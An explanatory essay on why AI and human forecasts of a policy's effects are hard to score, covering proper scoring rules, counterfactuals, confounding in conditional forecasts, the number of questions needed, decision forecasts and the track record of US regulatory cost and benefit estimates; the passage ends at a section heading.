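# Scoring AI forecasts of policy effects that take years to appear

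## Why are forecasts of a policy's effects hard to score?

Ministries and economists have long forecast the effects of laws, regulations and treaties for governments deciding whether to adopt them. AI systems now make such forecasts too. Most of these systems run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and answer in writing. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, rates AI forecasters as equal to or better than the best humans on ordinary questions about the future, such as who will win an election. It is much harder to establish whether they do as well on the effects of policies, and much of the difficulty is in scoring the forecasts.

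Forecasts of a policy's effects are hard to score because scoring them requires an estimate of what would have happened without the policy. In an invented example, a model forecasts that a bill requiring AI developers to report security incidents to a public agency will cut serious incidents by 20% within five years. The bill passes, and five years later the agency's count of serious incidents has risen from 100 a year to 130. The forecast could still be right. If the count would have reached 163 without the law, the law cut incidents by about a fifth, as forecast, but if it would have reached only 110, the law increased them. The count is also suspect, because an agency that receives compulsory reports will hear of incidents that developers used to keep quiet.

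People often confuse three questions about a bill like this. The first is whether the legislature will pass it. The second calls for a conditional forecast, the probability of some number of incidents given that the bill passes, whatever the reason. The third is what difference the law would make. The model's 20% is an answer to the third question, which is the hardest to score.

### How an ordinary forecast gets its score

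Scoring starts with resolution criteria, the written rules for which observation settles a question and when. For example, "Will the agency's annual report for 2031 list fewer than 100 serious incidents?" has resolution criteria, provided that the agency defines "serious", while "Will AI security improve?" has none. The annual report in this example is the resolver, the source used to settle the question.

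The forecaster gives a probability, everyone waits, and a formula compares the probability with what happened. The usual formula is the Brier score: the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For a forecast of 70%:

If the event happens: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09

If it does not: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time.

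The formula comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that existing scoring systems tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system" by reporting whatever would score well instead of what they expected. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to do this. Statisticians now call such a formula a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

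The proof that the Brier score is proper takes one line, which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, set out. Let the forecaster believe that the event has probability q, and let it state p. Its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, and that term is zero when p equals q. A rule that penalizes the gap between forecast and outcome without squaring it would encourage exaggeration. Someone who believes 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%. Under the Brier score, the same exaggeration raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.30. Prizes can encourage exaggeration again, though. MacKay (2025) points out in *Who has the best probabilities?* that in a winner-takes-all tournament, forecasters in second or third place near the end do best to gamble on extreme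 probabilities instead of reporting their real ones.

A forecaster can also be more or less well calibrated. Of all the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. No single outcome can show that a 70% forecast was badly calibrated, since the other 30% has to happen sometimes. Calibration also isn't enough, as ten rain forecasts in Brier's paper show. It rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated, would have told nobody which days to stay indoors, and would have scored 0.21. The actual forecasts, which did separate wet occasions from dry ones, scored about 0.10. (Brier's own figures are twice as large, because his version adds the squared gap for "rain" to the squared gap for "no rain".)

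Many policy forecasts concern an amount, like the 20% cut. For these, the forecaster states quantiles, such as the figures it thinks the result has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of falling below. Each quantile receives a penalty proportional to its distance from the result, with a heavier weight if the result falls on the side the forecaster thought less likely. The average penalty approximates the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) describe in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* as the Brier score added up over every possible threshold.

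All of these formulas need an observed outcome to compare with the forecast. Without one, they can't produce a score or guarantee honest forecasts.

### Two outcomes, of which one is missing

A policy effect is the difference between an outcome with the policy and the same outcome without it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gives the standard notation, which he credits to the statistician Donald Rubin. Take a unit u, which might be a pupil, a patient or a country. Let t be a treatment and c the alternative to it. Each unit has two potential outcomes: Y_t(u), the value that anyone would observe if u got the treatment, and Y_c(u), the value under the alternative. The effect is

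Y_t(u) − Y_c(u).

Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit, because it gets either the treatment or the control. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In one of his examples, a child spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. A test at the end of the year shows how the child did on that programme, but no test can show how the same child would have done that year on the old one.

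For the reporting law, u is the country over those five years, and Y_t is 130. Y_c is the counterfactual, what would have happened under the choice the legislature did not make, so it can't be observed. The model's answer also left "without the law" vague. Holland insists that an effect is always relative to some other cause, and here there are several possibilities. Developers might have reported nothing or set up a voluntary scheme, or the legislature might have passed a weaker bill the next spring. The law could cut incidents by 20% compared with no reporting and by 3% compared with the weaker bill, so a question writer has to choose one alternative for the forecast to have a definite meaning.

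Holland describes two ways around the problem, and both have drawbacks. The first is to assume that things would have stayed as they were. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on is sure the switch did it, because the light had stayed off until then. Here, that means assuming that serious incidents would have stayed at 100 a year without the policy, which is hard to believe when the technology changes from month to month.

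The other way is to estimate an average effect instead of the effect in a single case. If many units get the treatment and many do not, the difference between the two groups' average outcomes can reveal the average effect, even though each individual effect stays hidden, as in medical trials. But this requires enough units, and the result depends heavily on how they ended up in each group. Countries do not adopt reporting laws at random; a country that has just had a bad year of incidents is more likely to pass one. A careful study might still adjust for that and be used to resolve the forecast, but its finding would be an estimate with a margin of error. If it found a cut of 12%, plus or minus 15 percentage points, it would neither confirm nor refute a forecast of 20%.

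### The wait

Delay is a separate obstacle from being unable to observe what would have happened without the policy, though the two usually occur together. Delay is the only obstacle to scoring a forecast of the sea level in 2050, since anyone with a tide gauge will be able to check it that year. A temporary road closure has its effects within a week, but nobody can observe that same week without the closure. Forecasts of the reporting law's effects face both obstacles.

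How much the wait matters depends on what the score is for. ForecastBench compares AI forecasters with people, using questions from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket and from public data such as share prices. A new system appears on the main leaderboard 50 days after submission, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 post *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. That is soon enough to help someone choose between systems on the market. A five-year forecast takes about 36 times as long to score. If a model makes one in December 2026, the score arrives in December 2031, when developers will have replaced that model many times over.

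*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) counts even a wait of weeks or months as a drawback of testing models on real events. Another drawback it lists is that the real world provides only one timeline. The delay is easier to deal with, because forecasts can be scored sooner against a proxy, an earlier or easier measurement, if people trust it to track the real outcome. But waiting longer can't show what would have happened without the policy.

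### Four hundred policies

Even if both of those obstacles disappeared and the true effect of every policy became known overnight, scoring one forecast would reveal very little about the forecaster's skill, because any single score depends much more on luck. Telling a better forecaster from a worse one takes many questions, and the number is easy to calculate.

Let two forecasters answer the same questions, and let one of them have a Brier score that is better by 0.02 in the long run. On any one question the difference between their scores jumps about, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Over N independent questions the average difference then has a standard error of 0.2/√N. For the real gap of 0.02 to equal two standard errors, the usual rough threshold for ruling out luck,

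N = (2 × 0.2 / 0.02)² = 400.

Both inputs are realistic. *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported a Brier score of 0.096 for superforecasters (people who were among the most accurate in earlier tournaments) and 0.122 for the best language model of the time, a gap of 0.026. MacKay shows that the spread can't exceed the typical distance between the two forecasters' probabilities and comes close to it when events are near even odds. A spread of 0.2 therefore fits two forecasters who typically disagree by about 20 percentage points. If they typically disagree by only 10 points, a hundred questions are enough.

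Four hundred questions is, if anything, too few. With that many, the better forecaster's observed lead would clear the threshold only about half the time. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov require an 80% chance of detecting the lead, use a slightly looser threshold, and assume a typical disagreement of 15 points. They calculate that this takes about 350 questions for a gap of 0.02 and about 1,400 for a gap of 0.01. With a typical disagreement of 20 points, their formula gives roughly 620 questions for the 0.02 gap.

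MacKay won his mathematics department's forecasting tournament for the 2010 football World Cup, which had 64 matches, by a margin of 0.002, and he concluded that the winner had probably got lucky. Top forecasters are also hard to separate on the ForecastBench leaderboard. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that it cannot statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters because their confidence intervals overlap substantially, even though a new system typically has at least 225 resolved questions within about ten days.

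There aren't 400 laws that require AI developers to report security incidents. A question writer could still get 400 questions by combining fifty jurisdictions, four kinds of incident and two dates, but the questions wouldn't be independent. One wave of attacks, or one change in how developers protect their systems, would push many of the answers in the same direction. If the score differences on any two of those questions have a correlation of 0.1, the 400 carry about as much information as ten independent questions (400 divided by 1 + 399 × 0.1). Adding another 400 of the same kind would add almost no information.

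The shortage of comparable policies therefore makes it harder both to estimate what a law did and to find out who is good at forecasting what laws do, because both require averaging over many cases.

### Fast forecasts, slow checks

Human forecasts of policy effects are hard to score for the same reasons, but with AI there are far more of them. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, as Alexander notes, whereas anyone can put a question to an AI forecaster right now. Companies such as FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer conditional forecasts. A legislator's office could get an estimate for every amendment to a long bill in an afternoon, but it could not check any of them before the vote.

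The office can read the reasoning behind a forecast, but readers are poor judges of it. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, studied 5,190 written explanations from a geopolitical forecasting tournament, which other forecasters had rated for usefulness. The ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecasts and 0.62 with the length of the explanations, although longer explanations did not go with more accurate forecasts. Readers also hardly lowered their ratings for extreme confidence, which was the clearest sign of a bad forecast after the researchers controlled for everything else they measured. In a second dataset, with different readers and a different question, the correlation with accuracy was 0.19. Ratings become more informative when averaged over many explanations by the same person, but that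 again requires many forecasts.

Humans wrote those explanations, so the figures apply to AI only by analogy. The experiments that do involve AI offer little reassurance. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that the language model's messages were about four times as long as the human persuaders' messages, and that the advantage of arguing for the truth was clearest when the persuader was human. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate. People who saw only the prediction relied on it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. In a tournament, a well-written mistake is eventually exposed when the outcome is known, but the legislator with the 20% forecast and three pages of reasons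 has no such date to wait for.

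## Does a forecast of what happens "if the law passes" measure the law's effect?

A forecast of what happens if a law passes usually doesn't measure the law's effect. A legislator might ask an AI forecaster how likely some harm is if a bill passes and how likely it is if the bill fails, then treat the difference as the bill's effect. Both forecasts can be accurate and still make a law that prevents harm appear to cause it.

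FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, published an example in 2026. In *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, the writer plays a senior policymaker deciding whether to back a pause on training the most advanced AI models, and asks Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's model, for two conditional forecasts of an event, caused primarily by AI, that does more than $1 billion of damage. Opus 5 put the probability at about 62% if the US legislated a pause before the end of 2026 and about 8% if it did not. A policymaker who took the difference to be the pause's effect would conclude that a pause makes such an event nearly eight times as likely.

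The model's explanation doesn't support that conclusion. Opus 5 gave the pause a probability of only 1.5%, because the president and Congress both opposed one. Only a large shock would have made them reverse course within weeks, and a shock that large would probably bring heavy damage. FutureSearch fairly considers this a well-reasoned conditional forecast and faults the question. The 62% applies to the kind of world in which Congress would pass a pause, and most of the danger in that world existed before the vote.

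### How a helpful law comes to look harmful

In an invented example, a serious AI incident has a probability of 0.1 over the next few years. The legislature passes a law with probability 0.5 after an incident and 0.05 otherwise. Without the law, further harm has a probability of 0.5 after an incident and 0.05 otherwise. The law cuts each of these by a fifth, to 0.4 and 0.04, so it helps whether or not there has been an incident.

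If those years could run 20,000 times over, the average results would be:

| | Runs | Runs with harm |
|---|---|---|
| Incident, law passes | 1,000 | 400 |
| Incident, no law | 1,000 | 500 |
| No incident, law passes | 900 | 36 |
| No incident, no law | 17,100 | 855 |

Harm follows in 436 (23%) of the 1,900 runs where the law passes and in 1,355 (7.5%) of the 18,100 runs where it does not. A forecaster who gave these two percentages would be perfectly calibrated on both questions, but anyone who read the gap between them as the law's effect would think that the law triples the risk.

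The law's actual effect is the difference in harm between imposing it in all 20,000 runs and imposing it in none. With the law in every run, harm follows in 800 of the 2,000 runs with an incident and 720 of the 18,000 without one, or 7.6% of all runs. Without it, harm follows in 1,000 and 900 of those runs, or 9.5%, so the law prevents a fifth of the harm.

The two pairs of numbers differ because incidents occur in 10% of all the runs but in 53% of the runs where the law passes. The incident is a confounder, meaning that it causes both the policy and the outcome. Even a weak confounder can skew the forecasts. If an incident only doubled the chance of the law, from 0.05 to 0.1, the conditional forecasts would be 10.5% with the law and 9.3% without it.

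Lee and colleagues use the standard notation, P(Y | X), for the conditional forecast, where X is the law and Y is the harm. For the invented law, the conditional forecast is 23% and the causal forecast, P(Y | do(X)), is 7.6%. The causal forecast is the probability of the harm if someone imposed the law from outside and left the circumstances at that moment as they were.

The same thing can happen with policies that governments actually adopt. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) consider a pair of questions: how many Americans would die of COVID-19 if the government required face masks for at least three months, and how many would die if it did not. Governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying. A forecaster convinced that masks save lives could therefore correctly predict more deaths with the mandate than without it.

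Even without a common cause, the gap can mislead if the outcome causes the policy. The pseudonymous blogger dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), imagines a climate treaty that has no effect on emissions. Voters demand the treaty if rising emissions change the climate in frightening ways, so it tends to become law when emissions are higher.

A decision can also reveal something about the people who make it. In 2022 a play-money prediction market put the chance of a nuclear weapon being launched in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and prices in related markets implied 5.4% if it did not. Dynomight thought the declaration probably would raise the risk, because NATO and Russian planes would clash and the conflict would escalate. But the prices could have been the same if the declaration had no effect on the risk and only showed that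 NATO's leaders were aggressive and likely to send tanks as well.

Conditional forecasts are still useful. An insurer planning for the years after the invented law passes needs the 23%, because those years will probably also follow an incident. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide for customers, recommends conditional forecasts for events the customer can't control and a different product for choices the customer does control. A legislature deciding whether to pass a law controls that choice, so the second recommendation applies to it.

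### Scoring only the branch that happens

A conditional question gets a score only if its condition comes true. In dynomight's betting version, one person stakes $9 that emissions will rise if a treaty becomes law, and another stakes $1 that they will fall. If the treaty becomes law, the winner takes the other's stake; otherwise the bet is void and both get their money back. A second market covers emissions without the treaty, so one of the two markets always ends up void.

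Each pair of forecasts therefore yields a score for only one branch, so the difference between the branches, which is the number a policymaker wants, is never scored.

Conditional forecasts also require many questions, because a forecast of what happens if a law passes can be scored only if it passes. The invented law passes 9.5% of the time. Telling two good forecasters apart can easily take 400 scored questions, and getting that many scores for forecasts that assume passage would take about 4,200 laws like this one. For policies as unlikely as the pause, at 1.5%, it would take about 27,000. More than half of the runs in which the law passes also contain an incident, so the scores provide less evidence about how well someone forecasts the results of laws that pass when nothing has gone wrong.

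A proper scoring rule applied to a question about harm "if the law passes" rewards the conditional probability, not the causal estimate the legislature needs. If the conditional probability is 23% and the causal estimate is 7.6%, a forecaster who gives the causal estimate can expect a Brier score that is worse by (0.23 − 0.076)², or about 0.024, each time the law passes. That penalty is larger than the gap of 0.020 between superforecasters and the best language model on the ForecastBench leaderboard, which Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* in October 2025. A benchmark made up of conditional questions could therefore rank a system below its rivals for giving causal answers, and the top system might never have given one.

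There is little public evidence about how well AI handles even conditional questions. Alexander, who spoke to people at the Forecasting Research Institute for his November 2026 essay, reports that the Institute tested this about a year earlier. He says the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones and seemed not to understand the concept fully. He does not give the number of questions, the size of the gap or the names of the models, and the Institute's report from that period, by Bastani and colleagues, gives no separate score for conditional questions. A system that took "if the law passes" to mean "if someone imposed the law" would lose points on conditional questions, but Alexander's description is too brief to show whether the systems made that mistake.

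The result also comes from models that are now a year old. The experts Alexander spoke to expected conditional forecasting to improve gradually as models get smarter. They thought AI was still worse at it than top superforecasters, and they would not guess whether it was better or worse than an average smart person. The Institute is working on a benchmarking experiment that should give a better measure in a few months. It has already published ForecastBench-Sim, a benchmark of conditional questions drawn from simulated worlds.

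### Changing the question

Karger and colleagues propose asking what would happen if the policy took effect immediately, with everything else equal in the short run. Forecasters then don't need to consider the political circumstances in which a mask mandate would pass, and can concentrate on how masks affect the spread of a virus. For the invented law, a forecaster who follows the instruction gives an incident its ordinary probability of 0.1 and arrives at 7.6%.

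The word "immediately" matters because a forecaster asked in March 2020 about a mandate that begins in March 2021 has to imagine every state the pandemic might be in by then, estimate the effect of masks in each, and average the estimates.

The measured effect also depends on which forecast is used for comparison. Karger and colleagues subtract the forecast with the policy from an ordinary forecast of the outcome, and they acknowledge in a footnote that the ordinary forecast includes some chance that the government adopts the policy later. For the invented law, the ordinary forecast is 9.0%, so the subtraction gives an effect of 1.4 percentage points when the real one is 1.9. They suggest an optional further question about the outcome if the government does not implement the policy immediately.

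This repair relies on forecasters following the question and ignoring everything that adopting the policy would normally imply. Outcomes can't show whether they did, because the government will almost never adopt the policy on the day of the forecast, so Karger and colleagues pair the wording with reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters try to predict one another's answers. A law that appears overnight may also have fewer supporters and weaker enforcement than one that a legislature has debated for two years, so its effect may differ from that of any law the legislature would actually pass.

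### Adding conditions

Another fix is to include the confounder in the question. For the invented law, that means asking four questions instead of two. After an incident, the chance of harm is 40% with the law and 50% without it. If there is no incident, the chance is 4% with the law and 5% without it. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur, 10% and 90%, gives the correct overall chance of harm, which is 7.6% with the law and 9.5% without it.

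The Institute's experts told Alexander that a causal forecast is basically a combination of conditional forecasts like these. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 combinations, which would be unreasonable to ask of human forecasters but only costs more money with AI. Alexander reports that at least one company already tries something similar, and that no studies have tested how well it works.

Dynomight dislikes the idea for the same reason that many people distrust studies that "control for" a list of variables. The list has to contain everything that influences both the policy and the outcome, and nothing that the policy itself influences. Adjusting for a variable that misses some of that influence can be almost as bad as not adjusting at all. Suppose legislators learn of every incident through private briefings, but the forecaster's variable is "the press has reported an incident", which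 picks up four in five. Where the press has reported nothing, harm now appears in 10.5% of the runs with the law and 5.5% of those without it, because legislators are still reacting to incidents that the variable misses. The overall estimates are 12.9% with the law and 9.1% without it, so the law still looks harmful. Including a variable that the law influences, such as the number of later security breaches, also distorts the estimate. If the law works by preventing breaches, comparing worlds with equal numbers of them leaves out part of its benefit.

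Specifying dates in a conditional forecast can help with reverse causation. Dynomight discusses the economist Robin Hanson's idea of markets on whether a company should fire its chief executive. A falling share price can get a chief executive fired, which makes the firing look harmful. Traders can avoid this mistake by betting on the price two years from now, given a firing within the next month. The dates don't rule out a common cause of both the firing and a lower price, though. In dynomight's example, a billionaire who hates the chief executive has just bought the company and plans to wreck it out of spite. Everyone knows that the chief executive is terrible, but the firing would still be a good reason to sell the shares, because it would confirm rumours of the owner's plan.

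### Leaving the decision to chance

Confounding disappears if nothing that affects the outcome also affects the decision. Dynomight describes another of Hanson's suggestions, a market on what follows from an election result. Trades count only if the vote is almost tied, so that the winner is close to random. For a law, the equivalent would be a bill that passes or fails by a single vote. The method assumes that nothing else depends on the result being close. Dynomight's counterexample is a candidate who likes to undermine the legitimacy of elections. If that candidate lost narrowly, the result could start riots and tempt foreign enemies into a war, and the market would then make the opponent look like the dangerous choice. The method also voids nearly every question, since few votes are that close.

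The more reliable way is to randomise deliberately. Dynomight suggests announcing that a 20-sided die will determine how the decision is made. If the roll is 1 to 19, all bets are refunded and the decision-maker chooses freely and can consult the market prices. If it is 20, the bets stand and a coin toss determines the decision. An incident doesn't change the odds of a coin toss, so when the bets stand, the conditional forecast and the causal forecast are the same.

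A later post on the forum LessWrong about futarchy, a proposal to choose policies by prediction market, takes the idea further. The post, *no futarchy doesn't have this edt flaw*, suggests deciding at random only 0.1% of the time and voiding the market the other 99.9%. Readers objected that nobody would spend an hour researching a question with a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying out. The author answered that a sponsor with $10,000 to attract traders could promise $10 million if the market counts, and insure against that payout for only slightly more than $10,000. One reader replied that traders would probably want considerably more than a thousandfold increase to accept such odds.

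Another reader's objection, which is harder to answer, is that the scheme gives causal forecasts only for the actions of people who agree to take part. For example, someone who fears a lawsuit from Apple can't make Apple decide by lottery whether to sue. For laws, a legislature would have to agree to pass or reject some of its bills by coin toss, and then follow through. Even Dynomight, who proposed the die, hoped that NATO would not randomise its decision about the no-fly zone.

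### Asking the AI for the causal answer

A prediction market needs an observable event to decide who gets paid, but an AI forecaster will answer without one. Alexander's earlier essay, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), points out that a user can ask the AI to forecast a causal statement directly, even though there is no completely reliable way to grade the answer later. After he sent FutureSearch a draft, the company added a feature for forecasting causal statements.

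FutureSearch calls the results decision forecasts, and its announcement lists four requirements for them to work. First, a specific person must be making the decision. With a committee, the forecaster starts to reason about its members and what might have influenced them, which leads back to the conditional question. Second, the decider must supply the context. Third, the decision must be soon, or the forecaster has to predict how the world will change before the decision is made. Fourth, the decision must be hard to reverse. If a legislature that rejects a bill this month may well pass it next month, "no law" is not a stable alternative to compare with.

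The method adds a paragraph of instructions to the company's ordinary forecaster. They tell it to imagine being in the room with the decision-maker, treat each alternative as a separate hypothetical, and count all the consequences, including how other people react. FutureSearch's *Decision*, the technical documentation, adds that the forecaster should never reason from what the choice would reveal about the world. Customers can replace these assumptions with their own, which changes what the forecast means. For example, a sample request in FutureSearch's *Forecast a Decision* tells the forecaster to assume that nobody else would have paid for the project without the grant, which makes the grant's effect larger.

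The four requirements suit a donor much better than a legislature. Many people vote on a law, often after months of delay, and a later majority can repeal it. FutureSearch acknowledges that it did not fix its own example of the pause. Yet in its documentation it recommends decision forecasts whenever someone decides the matter, "whether that is you, your organization, a regulator or a government". FutureSearch sells these forecasts, and a government customer should follow the four requirements, which are stricter.

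The company does not appear to have published any test of how accurate decision forecasts are. It says they seem to work as well as advice from a great human forecaster, but it bases this on the system's reasoning that it has seen, which is weak evidence of accuracy.

Its main demonstration is FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*, which covers 18 proposals for work on AI safety at three levels of funding each. The forecasts cost $57 in total. For each proposal, the paper forecasts whether a named outsider will act on the work by the end of 2028. For ControlAI, which campaigns among politicians, the outcome is that 250 members of certain parliaments publicly sign its statements. The forecast probability is 39% with no donation, 54% with $250,000 and 70% with $1 million. For the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, full funding raises the probability only from 78%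 to 81%.

FutureSearch also gave three of the proposals to Claude Code, an off-the-shelf AI agent, with the same instructions about decisions. The agent estimated the chance of success with no donation at 25%, 55% and 28%, compared with 21%, 39% and 11% from FutureSearch's system. The 17-point gap on the third proposal is slightly larger than the estimated effect of fully funding it, which was 16 points. FutureSearch thinks the agent accepted ControlAI's own supporter counts too readily, but acknowledges that on the third proposal the agent found favourable evidence that FutureSearch's system had missed.

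FutureSearch says it is confident in the forecasts because its system has outperformed all the leading off-the-shelf agents on thousands of questions. That record is good evidence that the system can forecast events, but much weaker evidence that it can estimate the difference a donation makes. The results at the end of 2028 will add little evidence about such estimates, because each organisation will have received only one amount of money and at most one of its three forecasts can be scored.

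## How accurate were official forecasts of regulations and treaties?

In the cases that have been checked, more than half of official forecasts of a regulation's effects were off by more than 25%. Forecasts of benefits were mostly too high, while the errors in cost forecasts were more mixed. An AI forecaster has to beat this record, which took a lot of judgement to compile.

Most of the evidence comes from the United States. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) describes a series of executive orders, starting in 1981, that require federal agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of the rules they propose. The agencies have therefore produced many dated, written forecasts, but far fewer people have recorded the outcomes.

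### Forty-seven rules

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews these forecasts, checked their accuracy for 47 rules that five agencies had issued between 1975 and 1996 (OMB 2005). The rules covered subjects from cotton dust in textile mills to air bags and refrigerators. OMB compared the agency's forecast for each rule with a later estimate by academics or a government body. It called a forecast accurate if the later estimate came within 25% of it, and acknowledged that this threshold was arbitrary. Benefits mostly meant physical quantities, such as lives saved or tons of pollution prevented.

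| | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 18 | 19 | 2 | 8 |
| Costs | 12 | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Benefits relative to costs | 11 | 22 | 14 | 0 |

The zero in the bottom row is misleading. For 15 of the rules, only the benefits or only the costs had been checked, and OMB assumed that the unchecked forecast was accurate. Among the 32 rules with both checked, the forecast ratio of benefits to costs was accurate for 8, too high for 15 and too low for 9, so the pattern holds.

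The count of 18 accurate benefit forecasts also makes the agencies look better at forecasting than they were, because 12 of them concern pesticide bans. The benefit of those bans was defined as the reduction in use of the pesticide, which a ban that stays in force achieves by definition. Without those 12, 6 forecasts were accurate, 19 were too high and 2 were too low. The forecast benefits of the third brake light on cars were eight times too high, and later analysis found no benefits from three workplace safety rules, on logging, scaffolds and electric power generation.

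An AI system could probably have forecast the benefits of those 27 rules more accurately than the agencies did by cutting each official benefit forecast by a third, without knowing anything else about the rule. A test of AI skill should therefore compare the AI's forecasts with that sort of simple adjustment as well as with the official forecasts.

OMB thought the forecasts had some value despite its results. A forecast that scores badly can still support the right decision. For example, the road safety agency overstated the number of lives air bags would save by a factor of three or more, but when researchers redid the analysis with the right figure, air bags were still a relatively good investment.

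### One forecast, three verdicts

The best-known study of cost forecasts is *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000). It examined 28 rules, most of them American environmental and workplace safety rules, and found that the forecast of total cost was too high for 14 and too low for only 3. These overestimates don't necessarily mean that regulators exaggerate what their rules will cost.

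A rule's total cost depends on how much pollution it removes and the cost of removing each unit. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), an earlier version of the study, scored forecasts of the two separately for 25 rules. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had overestimated unit costs for three rules, underestimated them for four and got four about right. But it had overestimated the amount of pollution removed for four rules and underestimated it for only one. Some rules cost less than forecast because they removed less pollution than forecast. The researchers could not determine whether the total cost estimate was right for six of the 25 rules.

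One of their hypothetical cases shows how much a forecast's apparent accuracy can depend on the measure. An agency forecasts that 100 plants will each cut emissions from 100 units a day to 25, at a cost of $200,000 per plant. There turn out to be 200 plants, each initially emitting only 50 units a day, and compliance costs $100,000 per plant.

| | Forecast | Result | Verdict on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
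| Cost per plant | $200,000 | $100,000 | Too high |
| Total cost | $20 million | $20 million | Exactly right |
| Cost per unit of emissions removed | about $2,700 | $4,000 | Too low |

Each verdict is defensible. If the resolution criteria don't name the measure in advance, whoever does the scoring can choose the verdict.

Reviewers can disagree about whether a rule cost more or less than forecast. The 1970s standard for coke ovens required engineering controls that proved infeasible, and many plants never fully complied. Harrington and colleagues counted the costs as below the forecast because industry spent less than expected. OMB counted them as above the forecast because the controls would have cost more than the agency thought. The two teams also reached opposite conclusions about a ban on the pesticide dinoseb on peanut farms. After the ban, EPA let farmers use a cheaper substitute,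 but OMB objected that it was also less effective and that nobody had estimated the lost crops.

It is sometimes hard to decide which forecast to score. EPA analysed the cost of phasing out CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, in 1986 and again in 1988. Harrington and colleagues used the 1986 analysis because it had influenced the American decision to sign the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricts CFCs. They found that it generally overestimated costs. The 1988 analysis was more accurate, partly because in 1986 there was no commercial technology for producing the compound that later replaced CFCs in most new American car air conditioners. In its list, OMB dates the rule to 1988 and classes its cost estimate as accurate. An AI forecaster that updates its answer every week would produce hundreds of forecasts that could be scored, so a test has to specify the forecast date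 as well as the question.

Another weakness of the 25% test is that Harrington and colleagues also counted a forecast as accurate if the result fell anywhere within the agency's error bounds. A wide enough range always passes, so this rewards vagueness, which a proper scoring rule would not do. Where an agency gave only a single figure, nobody can now work out how confident it was. To compare an AI with that record, a researcher would have to score only the AI's median and discard its other quantiles.

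### What the forecasters got wrong

EPA (2014) reviewed some of its own rules in four case studies and said that a lack of comprehensive cost information had often limited the work. Fraas and colleagues, two of whom work at EPA, later reviewed 28 published studies covering 13 of the agency's rules. Only a few of the studies had enough data to estimate the full cost of compliance per unit, and even fewer provided any information about a rule's total cost. The studies mostly show how companies complied.

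For 10 of the 13 rules, companies complied in ways EPA had not expected. When it regulated locomotive emissions, EPA assumed that railways would rebuild most of their existing long-haul engines to the new standard within ten years. They rebuilt 6%, possibly because they preferred to accept higher running costs. The study that reports this relied mainly on a single industry expert. To meet the rule on arsenic in drinking water, many suppliers used an iron-based filtering material that EPA had left out of its analysis because the material was still in pilot testing.

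For eight of the rules, part of the error came from the baseline, the agency's forecast of what would have happened anyway. Harrington and colleagues cite the 1990 law on acid rain, whose cost forecasts did not account for about two million tons of sulphur dioxide reductions that resulted from railway deregulation and other changes unrelated to the law. A forecaster who predicted the law's effects correctly but missed the railway changes would still have got the total cost wrong. Crediting the law with the whole fall in emissions, as a later reviewer might, would have overstated its effect.

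The reviewer also has to estimate the baseline, and the better studies do this by finding something similar that the rule did not affect. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern 2018) reports on a project by the research institute Resources for the Future that made 34 comparisons of forecast and result across 24 regulations. One study examined a rule to keep a particular type of salmonella out of eggs by comparing illnesses from that type with illnesses from other types that are common in poultry but not in eggs, before and after the rule. If the rule worked, illnesses from the egg type should have fallen by more. The study neither ruled out nor established that the rule had no effect.

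Another study in the project compared paper mills covered by a pollution rule with mills that were not. Chloroform releases fell by almost exactly the amount EPA had forecast. Releases of benzene and similar compounds fell by about half the forecast amount, and fine particles did not fall significantly.

Across the project, Morgenstern found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours less regulation, reports that 10 of the 22 benefit forecasts were too high by at least 25%, 6 were relatively accurate and 6 were too low. This bias is milder than the one OMB found. Forecasts also seem to have improved after White House oversight expanded in 1981. Harrington and colleagues found that forecasts overestimated the reduction in pollution for four of the five federal rules from before that date, compared with five of the 13 after it. The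 relevant comparison for an AI forecaster is an agency's current analysis, which may be better than the historical average.

### A fuel law that missed for several reasons

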